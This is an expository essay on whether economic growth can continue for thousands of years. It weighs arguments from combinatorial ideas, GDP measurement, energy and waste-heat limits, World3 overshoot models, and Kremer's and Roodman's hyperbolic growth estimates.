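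Hanson expects the present period of fast growth to be an interruption between two much longer slow ones. In *This is the Dream Time* he predicts that our distant descendants will have much in common with our hunting ancestors, and will find our "brief period of very rapid growth" foreign. He held to that comparison fifteen years later, in Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime drift*, though he thought he had missed other things. The fast period may not be close to ending, however. MacAskill points out that the argument gives no reason to single out the present century over others in the next few thousand years, which matters for any claim that people alive now have unusual influence.

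## The argument that growth can continue because value is not tied to matter

Caplan's objection to Hanson, that economics is about value and not matter, leads to the best case for continued growth. Economists who make this case accept that matter and energy are finite, but argue that growth comes mostly from finding better ways to use them, and that the supply of better ways is practically inexhaustible.

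### The steady American record

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while almost everything Americans produce has changed. Hudson's *Economic growth* describes modern growth as a succession of new products and industries, from cotton goods to steam power, iron and steel. No single industry can grow quickly forever, but so far newer ones have taken over in time to keep the whole economy growing. Total US output has grown faster, by 3.3% a year since 1890, because the population also grew. If the population levels off, total output will grow only as fast as output per person.

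This record is short as a guide to the distant future. Growth of 2% a year produces about four doublings in 150 years and would produce 286 in ten thousand years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, even this steady growth required an exponentially growing number of researchers, and both stagnation and much faster growth are plausible.

### Recipes and combinations

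The case for continued growth therefore needs a reason to expect new ideas to keep coming. Paul Romer offers one in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, where he compares ideas to recipes. Cooking more of the same dish uses up ingredients, but a better recipe gets more value from the same ingredients. His examples include coffee cups redesigned so that one lid fits every size, which saves shops time and storage space.

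To show how many recipes remain untried, Romer counts the ways to mix four of about a hundred chemical elements in simple whole-number proportions. He gets 330 billion mixtures, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. His count is 24 times too high because it treats different orderings of the same ingredients as different mixtures. The correct figures, about 13 billion mixtures and 37,000 years, support his point almost as well. Atoms can also form ordered structures, so mixtures are only a small part of what is possible. Romer's example is the milk cow, a chemical refinery that repairs and copies itself. In *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, he calls this abundance "combinatorial explosion" and uses it to explain how growth could be unlimited in a world with finite resources.

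Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) applies the same reasoning to ideas. In his model, researchers combine two existing ideas and, with enough money and luck, get a new one to combine with others. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so the number of untested pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Weitzman concludes that there will always be plenty of possible ideas, and that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn them into usable ones.

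A vast number of possible recipes doesn't guarantee vast growth, however. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats the value of each new recipe as a random draw. If each extra unit of value makes a recipe rarer by the same factor (an exponential distribution), the best of N draws is worth roughly ln N times the average draw. With n ingredients that a cook can include or leave out, there are 2^n recipes, so the best is worth about 0.69n times the average. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the value of the best one. Growth can still be steady, as long as the number of ingredients keeps growing exponentially.

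### Possible states and atoms

Some readers of Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On* objected that he should have counted possible arrangements of atoms instead of atoms. A new algorithm can be worth a great deal without using more matter than the one it replaces. One reader estimated that a galaxy's worth of matter could hold about 10^105 bits, which means it has about 2^(10^105) possible states. That number is far larger than the factor by which an economy would grow in ten thousand years at 2% a year.

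Others replied that more possible states need not mean more value. A computer with ten times as much memory has astronomically more possible states, but it can open only about ten times as many browser tabs.

Jones's treatment of recipes helps clarify the disagreement. Suppose that the value of arrangements follows an exponential distribution and, very generously, that an average arrangement of the galaxy is already worth as much as today's world economy. The best of 2^(10^105) arrangements would then be worth about 7 × 10^104 of today's economies, and 2% growth would reach that level in about 12,200 years. Multiplying the number of bits by 100 would add only about 230 years. Counting states instead of atoms would therefore extend growth by a few thousand years.

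Growth could last far longer if each doubling of value, rather than each extra unit, makes an arrangement rarer by the same factor, as in a Pareto distribution. If arrangements twice as valuable were always four times as rare, 2% growth could last more than 10^106 years. But there would have to be arrangements twice as good as almost any we could find, then others twice as good as those, and so on, and the people or other minds enjoying them could never approach the limit of what they can value.

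### A year billions of times better

Karnofsky argues in his second post that human minds would reach such a limit. He starts from his imagined galaxy of one person per atom, each having a "perfect year" made up only of supremely good seconds. After another 1,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 20 billion times larger, so each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better than the perfect year.

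Karnofsky also imagines a single experience worth 10^71 times today's world output. Someone who cared only about average outcomes would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If every atom in the galaxy were a person and each took the gamble, they would probably all die. He thinks nothing recognisable as human enjoyment could be worth that risk.

The gamble is a less convincing argument than the perfect year, because it would also rule out growth that has already happened. American income per person rose about seventeenfold between 1870 and 2014. By the same reasoning, an American in 1870 should have accepted a 1 in 17 chance of living on a 2014 income and a 16 in 17 chance of death. Hardly anyone would have, so an income seventeen times higher evidently does not make a life seventeen times as valuable in the sense relevant to the gamble. Karnofsky admits that the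 gamble's assumption about attitudes to risk is "iffy".

Another reader tried to derive a limit on value from the risks people accept. If someone would rather face a one-in-a-million chance of death than pay $1,000, they value their life at less than a billion dollars. If they would also refuse to risk everyone's death for a one-in-a-million chance of any reward, then no reward can be worth more than about 10^25 dollars to them. A defender of continued growth replied that the $1,000 reflects today's incomes, and that richer people would pay more to avoid the same risk. This is a good reply to a limit stated in dollars, but it doesn't show that a mind's capacity for satisfaction can grow without limit.

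Karnofsky accepts that other kinds of minds might value things far more than we do, but he doubts that they would reach that point by growing 2% a year. If people ever understood what they value and how to arrange matter to produce it, he expects they would soon get close to the maximum. Progress might stay gradual because, as in Weitzman's model, finding good ideas among the many possible ones takes resources, but this doesn't show that it would stay gradual for ten thousand years.

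### What output means over thousands of years

Karnofsky's 2% refers to growth in whatever makes output valuable, but economists measure real growth by averaging the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to output. Statisticians usually calculate this by dividing the growth of spending by an index of price changes, and they multiply the yearly results together to compare distant years.

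They link years in this way because using one year's prices throughout gives absurd results. Romer paid $1,000 per million transistors of computer memory in 1985 and less than $10 in 2005. Ten billion transistors would count as $10 million of output at 1985 prices but less than $100,000 at 2005 prices. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* explains that using later prices has the opposite problem, because goods whose prices have collapsed hardly count even if their quantities have grown enormously.

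Linking works well for comparisons over short periods, but the result can depend on the path an economy took as well as on where it ended up. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more of their money on quartets, so measured growth falls toward 1% even though everyone is better off. If the quartets later disappear, people have the same amount of food as if nobody had ever invented quartets, yet measured output is lower.

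Trammell shows that such problems would disappear if everyone had the same tastes and spent the same share of their income on each good however rich they were. In reality, the rich spend a much smaller share on basic food. Better data cannot fix this, although statisticians could in principle correct for other gaps, such as the benefits of free software, by asking people how much money they would accept to give up the software.

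In another of Trammell's examples, measured growth has almost nothing to do with matter. People can get only limited satisfaction from any one good. Each new good starts out scarce and eventually becomes free, as online copies of the *Canterbury Tales* now are, and by then people are spending their money on newer goods. Measured output grows exponentially at a constant rate forever, while satisfaction rises by only a fixed amount each period.

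In Trammell's equations, by the time measured output has grown 10^70-fold, satisfaction has risen only about 80-fold. Output would grow at almost the same rate even if nobody took more than 20 units of any good, including the free ones, and the total quantity of goods would then rise only about 800-fold.

The number of atoms in the galaxy therefore sets no general limit on real output as economists measure it. But "10^70 times today's output" has no fixed meaning. If the list of goods and the spending shares were fixed, it would mean vastly more of those goods, whereas in Trammell's example it means a few hundred times as many things and a much smaller gain in satisfaction than the number suggests. Tastes also matter. MacAskill's lover of dodo meat prefers an earlier century, and no price data could prove that preference wrong.

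The claim that growth can continue is partly defensible if growth is measured in the official way, but that measure doesn't capture how much better life would become. Karnofsky's objection still applies to the claim that life itself would become 10^70 times better.

Trammell tentatively suggests that people's constant shift toward newer, scarcer goods helps explain why frontier growth has been so steady. If he is right, America's constant 2% growth rate does not show that technology or living standards have improved at a constant pace.

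### A physicist and an economist at dinner

Thomas Murphy examined the question through prices in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (Resilience, 2012), his account of a dinner conversation with an economics professor. He wrote it from memory and warns that it gives more space to his own side. The economist soon accepted that energy use on Earth must eventually level off, partly because all the energy people use ends up as heat, but he thought output could keep growing.

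The economist first suggested greater efficiency. Murphy replied that electric motors are already about 90% efficient and that power stations, at around 30%, might double their efficiency only once more. The economist then proposed virtual goods, such as a weekend in Paris that needs no travel. Murphy answered that people would still have to eat, that the computers would need power, and that some people would refuse to live that way.

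Murphy then turned to spending on energy, which he put at roughly 10% of output. If output grows while energy use and the price of energy stay constant, that share shrinks. At 2% growth it would fall to 1% in 116 years. After about a thousand years, an average person could buy the world's entire energy supply with one year's income. Murphy argued that this is impossible because people would bid up the price of something they all need. The economist agreed that energy's share of spending must have a floor and suggested 1%. Murphy concluded that once the share reached that floor, the price of energy would have to rise in step with output, leaving inflation but no real growth.

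This conclusion doesn't follow, and the economist conceded it too easily. Suppose energy stays at 1% of spending and its quantity never changes, while the quantity of everything else grows by 2% a year. Real growth is then 99% of 2%, or 1.98%. Energy becomes more expensive relative to other goods, but that is not general inflation. Growth would end if we could no longer get more of anything else from the same energy.

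A good in fixed supply can also slow growth if people spend a rising share of their income on it. If energy took 90% of spending, 2% growth in everything else would add only 0.2% to output. Trammell thinks natural beaches, historical artefacts or "the human touch" could slow growth in this way.

Over dessert, the economist argued more convincingly that chefs could keep inventing desserts that people prefer, using the same ingredients and energy. Murphy was unimpressed, since all food "goes in the same place". Afterwards, he conceded that life could keep improving with constant energy use, perhaps for thousands of years. He called this development rather than growth and doubted that it could continue at 2% a year. By then, the two disagreed mainly about how fast life could improve and what to call it.

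### What evidence could settle

In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani suggest that the debate between natural scientists and economists has lasted so long partly because the two groups lack a common framework. Some of the disagreement can be tested. If energy use stays flat for decades, slowing growth and a rising share of spending on energy would support Murphy, while continued output growth and a persistently low share would support the economist.

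Researchers can also study how quickly good ideas become rare. In a field where they test many candidates, such as drug compounds, they can see whether testing ten times as many adds a fixed amount to the best result, which would fit an exponential distribution, or multiplies it, which would fit a Pareto one. But results from one field, over the range tested so far, could not show what happens across all possible arrangements of matter.

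Another century of 2% growth would settle very little, because it would amount to fewer than three of the doublings Karnofsky allows. No observation could establish whether people ten thousand years from now are 10^70 times as rich as we are. Even with complete records of everything they made and bought, the answer would depend on whose tastes we used to compare their goods with ours.

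## The argument that energy limits and overshoot will end growth

At the present growth rate, the economy would take several thousand years to reach the limit set by the number of atoms. Limits on energy are much nearer, because a fixed amount of sunlight reaches the Earth and the planet can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. If energy use kept growing at its historical rate, it would reach these limits in about four centuries. Some writers expect growth to end within decades and output to fall afterwards, because they think people will use up or damage what the economy depends on before they respond.

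### Four hundred years of growing energy use

In 2022, Murphy projected future energy use from a starting level of 18 terawatts (trillion watts), or about 570 exajoules a year. He assumed growth of 2.3% a year, which is close to the average for the past century and multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years.

The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about ten thousand times as much power as people now use. On Murphy's assumptions, energy use would exceed all of it in just over 400 years. It would pass the Sun's total output in about 1,300 years, and the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy 1,100 years after that. The galaxy is too large for people to reach all of those stars in that time.

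Energy use now grows more slowly, at 1% to 2% a year. At 1.5% growth, it would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 615 years, and at 1%, in about 920 years.

Murphy tries to prove that growth cannot continue by assuming that it does and deriving an absurd result. He writes that this result is "in no way" a prediction. He expects growth in energy use to end within decades, as fossil fuels run down and population growth slows.

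### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's fuel warms the engine, the brakes and the air the car pushes aside, and a lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If people release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

Murphy estimates the surface temperature T, in kelvin, as

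T = [(S + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of its cross-section. The heat people release, p, is about 0.14 watts on the same basis. The constant σ (sigma), 5.67 × 10^−8, relates temperature to radiation, and the 4 appears because a sphere's surface is four times its cross-section. The final 33 degrees is a rough allowance for greenhouse gases. For today, the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The table applies it to energy use that grows tenfold every century.

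| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 180 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 18,000 | 9 |
| 400 | 180,000 | 65 |

Shortly after the last row, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. Murphy points out in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that even fusion would not prevent this, and neither would power beamed down from satellites. Solar panels on the ground and wind turbines add much less heat, because they capture energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they can never supply more than the sunlight that arrives. Moving industry into space would keep the heat off the Earth, but at 2.3% growth it would postpone the limit by only about 900 years, until energy use matched the Sun's whole output.

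Waste heat is a minor problem today compared with carbon dioxide. It is about a thirtieth of the current imbalance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. This figure averages both waste heat and the imbalance over the Earth's whole surface, as scientists usually do for the imbalance. Murphy puts the fraction at about a tenth because he divides waste heat by the Earth's cross-section instead.

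These calculations support the claim that energy use will level off, but not that it will collapse. The table's figures imply that people could use ten times as much energy as they do now for thousands of years, and that the waste heat would warm the planet by a tenth of a degree.

### Can output grow without more energy?

Output could keep growing even if energy use levels off, which economists call decoupling. It is relative when energy use rises more slowly than output, and absolute when energy use falls while output grows.

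There is strong evidence of relative decoupling, meaning that energy use has grown more slowly than output. World output roughly quadrupled between 1976 and 2017, while energy use rose about 2.3-fold between 1973 and 2017. Murphy finds that energy use per dollar of output fell by 1.1% a year from about 1960 to 2020. Since then, output has grown by about 3% a year and energy use by 1% to 2%.

Absolute decoupling is harder to find. Energy use has levelled off in several rich countries, partly because they import more of their goods, but world energy use has not yet begun a lasting decline. Murphy cites research finding that people respond to greater efficiency by using more energy, which cancels the saving.

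Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies absolute decoupling after 2035, with energy use falling by 6% over the following 25 years. If output grew by 2% a year, energy use per dollar would have to fall by about 2.2% a year, twice as fast as in Murphy's data. Replacing coal with solar power could provide part of that decline. Power stations turn only about 37% of their fuel's energy into electricity, and many statistics count all the fuel a coal plant burns but only the electricity a solar panel produces. Replacing a coal plant with solar panels therefore cuts measured energy use by more than half for the same electricity, but this reduction can happen only once per plant.

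Murphy thinks efficiency might about double overall, which would take seventy years at 1% a year. After that, growth would have to come from goods and services that need little energy, and he doubts that these can make up the whole economy. In one illustration, half of economic activity depends on physical resources when their use stops growing, and that share can never fall below a quarter, so output can only double before it stops growing too.

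This is a version of the argument he made to the economist at dinner, and it has the same weakness. Even if physical goods must keep a minimum share of spending, the quantity of everything else can keep rising. Still, the decades in which output grew faster than energy supply cannot show that output would keep growing for centuries if energy supply were fixed, because supply was rising in those decades.

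### Fossil fuels as a single pulse

The argument that growth will end earlier starts with the economy's dependence on fossil fuels. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), the American geologist M. King Hubbert plotted the use of coal, oil and gas on a timeline running thousands of years into the past and the future. On that scale, fossil fuel use forms a narrow spike. Because the total supply is finite, production has to start near zero, reach at least one peak and return to near zero.

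Forecasters use a method named after Hubbert to estimate how much fossil fuel people will ever extract. They divide each year's production by all production to date and plot the result against that running total. If the points fall along a straight line, they extend the line to zero and read off the total there. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a post on a blog sympathetic to the idea of collapse, Warm (2026) gets 2,050 billion tonnes for the world this way. When he treats China separately, he gets 1,800 billion. He estimates that people have already used about half of the fossil fuels outside China.

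Dividing the same data differently changed the total by 250 billion tonnes. New techniques can also change it, as Warm acknowledges when he lists American shale oil among the recent additions to supply. The pulse will end, but this method can't reliably predict when.

Energy could also stay plentiful after fossil fuels. Hubbert expected nuclear power to take over and showed it lasting far longer than the fossil-fuel spike. Sunlight could replace fossil fuels many times over, though Murphy notes that building the equipment to collect it uses up minerals. Energy use would fall permanently only if the replacements came too slowly. Warm puts renewables at about 17% of world energy use and says they have so far mostly added to fossil fuels instead of replacing them.

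### How overshoot works

The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows and her co-authors define overshoot in *Beyond the Limits* as growing "so large so quickly that limits are exceeded". An economy can exceed its limits for a while by drawing on a stored resource.

Imagine a town that pumps water from an underground reservoir. Rain adds 100 units a year, and the reservoir holds 3,000. The town's use has just reached 100 units and is growing by 3% a year. The stored water covers the shortfall, so nobody notices that use has passed the sustainable level. About 37 years later, the reservoir is empty. By then the town uses about 300 units a year, but only 100 are available, so its use has to fall by two-thirds.

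A reservoir twice as large would last only about twelve years longer, and by then the town would have to cut its water use by more than three-quarters. The outcome would be worse if pumping damaged the ground so that it held less rain.

The town could avoid all this by limiting its use to 100 units as soon as it reached that level. Whether growth ends in a plateau or a fall therefore depends on how quickly people respond. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) models a planet with limited resources and a limited capacity to absorb waste. The model reaches a stable balance when growth responds to waste immediately, but its authors warn that delays could destabilise that balance. They also say the model is not a calibrated prediction of collapse and cannot settle whether shortages or waste would end growth first.

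Murphy thinks the world has probably overshot already, because ecological damage is still accumulating. The accumulating damage is evidence that present practices cannot continue unchanged, but how far output would have to fall depends on how much of the damage people could stop without producing less.

### The World3 model

The best-known attempt to simulate global overshoot began with Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1970, after a meeting of the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, he sketched a model of the world economy and its environment. A team led by his former student Dennis Meadows developed it into World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used World3 to simulate the years from 1900 to 2100.

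World3 tracks stocks such as people, factories, farmland, resources and pollution. At each step, it updates every stock by adding what flows in and subtracting what flows out. The level of one stock can affect the flows into and out of others. For example, more factories produce more pollution, which later reduces harvests. The science writer Brian Hayes, who rebuilt the model for his 2012 American Scientist article *Computation and the Human Predicament*, counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and starting values.

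In the standard run, industry and population grow exponentially until ores and fuels become scarce. Industry then has to devote more of its equipment to extracting them, which leaves less for new factories, farming and health services. Industrial output falls, food runs short and the death rate rises. Population keeps growing for some time after industry peaks because of delays in the system.

Doubling the initial resources allows more growth but also more pollution, which then causes the collapse. In *Update to limits to growth*, Gaya Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. The last column below gives the number of variables for which each scenario was among the closest fits.

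| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Resource depletion causes collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution causes collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | The rising cost of technology causes moderate declines | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, with smaller families and limits on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

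The counts add up to more than ten because Herrington counted a tie once for each tied scenario. Two of the variables had no scenario that fitted well enough to count.

In the two best-fitting scenarios, growth stops by about 2030, but only one of them ends in collapse. They barely differ before 2020, so data available in 2019 could not distinguish them. A close fit also doesn't mean a scenario's assumptions have come true. The comprehensive technology scenario assumed that pollution emissions would be 10% lower in 2020 than in 2000, but carbon dioxide emissions had been rising.

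### Refitting the model

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted World3's constants to match about fifty years of data. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with business as usual. In the adjusted model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030, and pollution peaks about fifty years later than before.

The better fit has weaknesses. The error rose for three of the eight variables (food, resources and human welfare). One constant, the share of working-age people in the labour force, rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. Nebel and colleagues say that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's equations hold only while growth continues, since a collapse would change how societies work. By their account, World3 therefore cannot show how far or how fast output would fall.

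Warm wrote in January 2026 that the slump their version implied for 2025 or earlier "did not occur". He raised the initial stock of resources by 19% to match vehicle production figures, which moved the peak later. Three resource values fitted the data about equally well, and he thinks production in 2026 to 2028 will help show which is best.

According to Warm, industrial output under business as usual peaked in 2010 in the original book, about 2018 in the technical volume that followed, and about 2020 in the version Herrington used. Nebel and colleagues' version put the peak in 2023. Critics have often exaggerated the failure by wrongly claiming that the 1972 book predicted resources would run out by 1990. But the model's peak has moved later each time the old date approached, so the model is weak evidence that the next date is right.

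### Prices and substitutes

Economists objected to World3 from the start because it has no prices. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that as a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it, producers look for more, and inventors develop substitutes. In the example of the town and its reservoir, the price of water would rise well before the water ran out.

World3 leaves little room for this because it combines coal, iron, diamonds and every other non-renewable material into a single stock that can only shrink. Solow also objected to Forrester's assumption that population grows faster as people get richer, since birth rates in richer countries have fallen. William Nordhaus showed that changing a few of Forrester's assumptions changed the outcome dramatically, and he attacked the later version of World3 in *Lethal Model 2* (1992). According to *The Limits to Growth and the Return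 of Models of Doom*, a 2026 history of the dispute, Martin Weitzman estimated that technological progress was perhaps forty times as large as needed to make up for resource depletion.

A group at the University of Sussex tested the approach on the past. When they started the simulation in 1850 instead of 1900, it produced a collapse by 1970.

Defenders of World3 reply that collapse does not depend on one set of numbers. Herrington cites later tests in which small changes to the constants altered the path but did not prevent overshoot and collapse. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) describes the same unresolved dispute, in which critics object that many of the constants have not been validated and supporters reply that many runs end in collapse. But those runs share the same basic equations, so if the equations omit ways in which people adapt, changing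 the numbers will not correct the omission.

The objection about prices is much more convincing for resources that people own and sell, such as copper or oil, than for pollution, because nobody has to pay for using the atmosphere unless a government makes them. Herrington notes that taxes do not cover the full social cost of pollution, and that indirect subsidies to fossil fuels amount to 6.4% of world output. *The Limits to Growth* was also close in its projection of carbon dioxide, which it expected to reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if fossil-fuel use continued to grow. The actual figure was about 370.

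Climate change is therefore a more plausible route to overshoot than running out of minerals. Its effects are delayed, carbon dioxide accumulates, and prices give little warning. Nordhaus nevertheless estimated the cost of warming in the middle of this century at no more than 2% of world income, about a year's growth in output per person. Later damage could be much worse, but we can't use World3 to estimate it, because the model treats all pollution, from pesticides to nuclear waste, as a single quantity.

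## The argument that growth speeds up as the economy grows

Over the last ten thousand years, the economy's growth rate has risen as the economy has become larger. In World3, by contrast, growth is exponential, at a constant rate, until resources or pollution stop it. Several economists attribute the historical rise to a feedback between population and ideas. Part of this feedback stopped working around 1960. If it all still worked as it once did, growth would become many times faster within decades.

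### How population and ideas feed each other

More people have more ideas, because everyone has some chance of inventing something useful. Ideas are non-rival, so each one can raise output wherever people learn of it. Higher output then feeds more people, who have still more ideas.

The last step comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. If he was right, better technology made pre-industrial societies larger but not much richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, using differences in land between countries. They found that around 1500, places with more productive land had denser populations but about the same income per person as everywhere else.

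Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the three steps into a short model. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · p^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Income per person, A · p^(α−1), therefore falls as population grows. Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once to the level where income equals subsistence, so population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share of output, 1 − α, is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

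Kremer also assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Technology then grows at a rate of g · p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

growth rate of population = g · p / (1 − α)

When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population size, population would grow only exponentially. By contrast, an animal population with a fixed food supply grows more slowly as it gets larger.

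The prediction applies to the whole world, or to societies with no contact between them, so it does not imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. Kremer points out that Belgium is richer than Zaire, despite having fewer people, because it can use technology from anywhere. Among isolated societies, he found that those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population. This is useful evidence because a worldwide trend that happened to rise alongside population could not explain differences between these societies. But they also differed in other ways, such as climate.

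Kremer's main test uses estimates of world population since 1 million BC. The table shows some of these estimates, each with the population growth rate from that date to his next estimate. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
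| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 6.7 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The rule fits the rows from 1000 to 1960 well, when population grew elevenfold and its growth rate about elevenfold. It fits earlier dates poorly, although the data for those dates are the least reliable.

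Kremer estimated B by regressing the growth rate between each pair of dates on the population at the start. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports the results as 1.03, or 1.22 when the data stop in 1960. The value depends heavily on the period. Between 5000 BC and 1960, population grew about 600-fold and its growth rate rose 60-fold, which corresponds to a B of about 0.64.

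B could also be below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Kremer considers this possibility using an equation from Jones, which amounts to adding the difficulty parameter β to the model. The scale effect then becomes

B = 1 − β(1 − α)

If land's share is one-third, growth speeds up as long as β is below 3, and B is two-thirds when β = 1. In a version of the model with tools and buildings as well as land and labour, land's share might be only a tenth. Growth would then speed up as long as β is below 10, and B would be 0.9 when β = 1.

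### The hyperbolic equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used this mathematics before Kremer proposed his explanation. In *Doomsday*, they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals mostly compete with one another, whereas people can communicate and form coalitions until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then grow faster, not slower.

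In the notation that Roodman uses, their equation is

y′ = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is population or output, y′ is its increase per year, and s sets the scale. Dividing by y gives a growth rate of s · y^B. When B is above zero, the solution is

y = [s · B · (T − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the current date and T is the date at which y becomes infinite. The growth rate at any time is 1 divided by B times the number of years left until T. Von Foerster and his co-authors estimated B at about 1.01 and T at late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and named Friday 13 November as doomsday.

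With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or about 68%, of the time of the one before. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, so if it followed the equation exactly, the next doubling would take 13 years, and the ones after that 9, 6 and 4 years. All the later doublings together, infinitely many of them, would take

19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 41 years

Output would therefore become infinite in about 2060.

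### Roodman's model

A smooth growth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Kremer's regressions allow for such events by adding a random error to the growth between each pair of dates. Roodman instead puts random shocks inside the growth process, so each one affects everything that follows. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows later growth, since growth depends on size. People might invent the wheel a thousand years early in one simulated history and never in another.

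His equation for the change in world output, Y, over a very short time is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + q · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic equation. The second allows for steady losses, such as worn-out equipment or forgotten skills, and the estimated value of q is close to zero. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a step in a random walk and σ sets the size of the steps. Roodman chose the square-root form because it lets him calculate the exact probability of any later level of output, although he warns that it may misstate how random history was.

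To test the method, he simulated thousands of histories with a known B of 0.552 and then tried to recover that value from each. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for estimates made with Kremer's method.

Roodman's preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion of world output in 1990 dollars. They end in 2019, with output of $73.6 trillion. He gives the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones. He avoids De Long's method of inferring early incomes from population growth. He makes no special adjustment for new goods, because he can't tell how much product quality improved before 1800.

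With these data, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. The paper was posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but its text dates from June 2020, so these estimates use no data from after 2019.

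Other choices of data change the date but still lead to an explosion. The first row below is the preferred version. The last three rows use the same period and spacing of data for other quantities.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| World output from 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| World output from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
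| World output from 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| Output per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 |

Roodman prefers ten-year gaps because yearly data include short booms and slumps, which can hide a long-run tendency to accelerate. The fits for output per person are poor. With the settings from those fits, the typical simulated history starting in 10,000 BC explodes before 6600 BC.

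Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the projected date of the explosion. When Roodman cut the earliest outputs by almost two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Recent data matter much more. If the preferred series stops in 2000 instead of 2019, the median date is 2031, sixteen years earlier.

### Why the model's date is earlier than the example's

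The example above has the same B as Roodman's model but gives a date 13 years later because it starts from how fast the economy actually doubled, whereas the growth rate in Roodman's model depends only on the economy's size. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, his estimates of s and B imply growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%.

An economy growing at 7.1%, with B = 0.55 and no shocks, would reach infinity after about 1/(0.55 × 0.071), or 25 years, around 2044. Random shocks delay the median date to 2047. The example also overstates present growth, though by less, since an economy on the example's curve would have been growing by 4.4% a year in 2019. At the actual rate of 2.9%, with the same B, the economy would reach infinity in about 2082.

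World output has therefore fallen well below the curve. Roodman measured this by fitting the model only to data before a given date, then checking where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations that began in 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would come in random order, without long runs of either.

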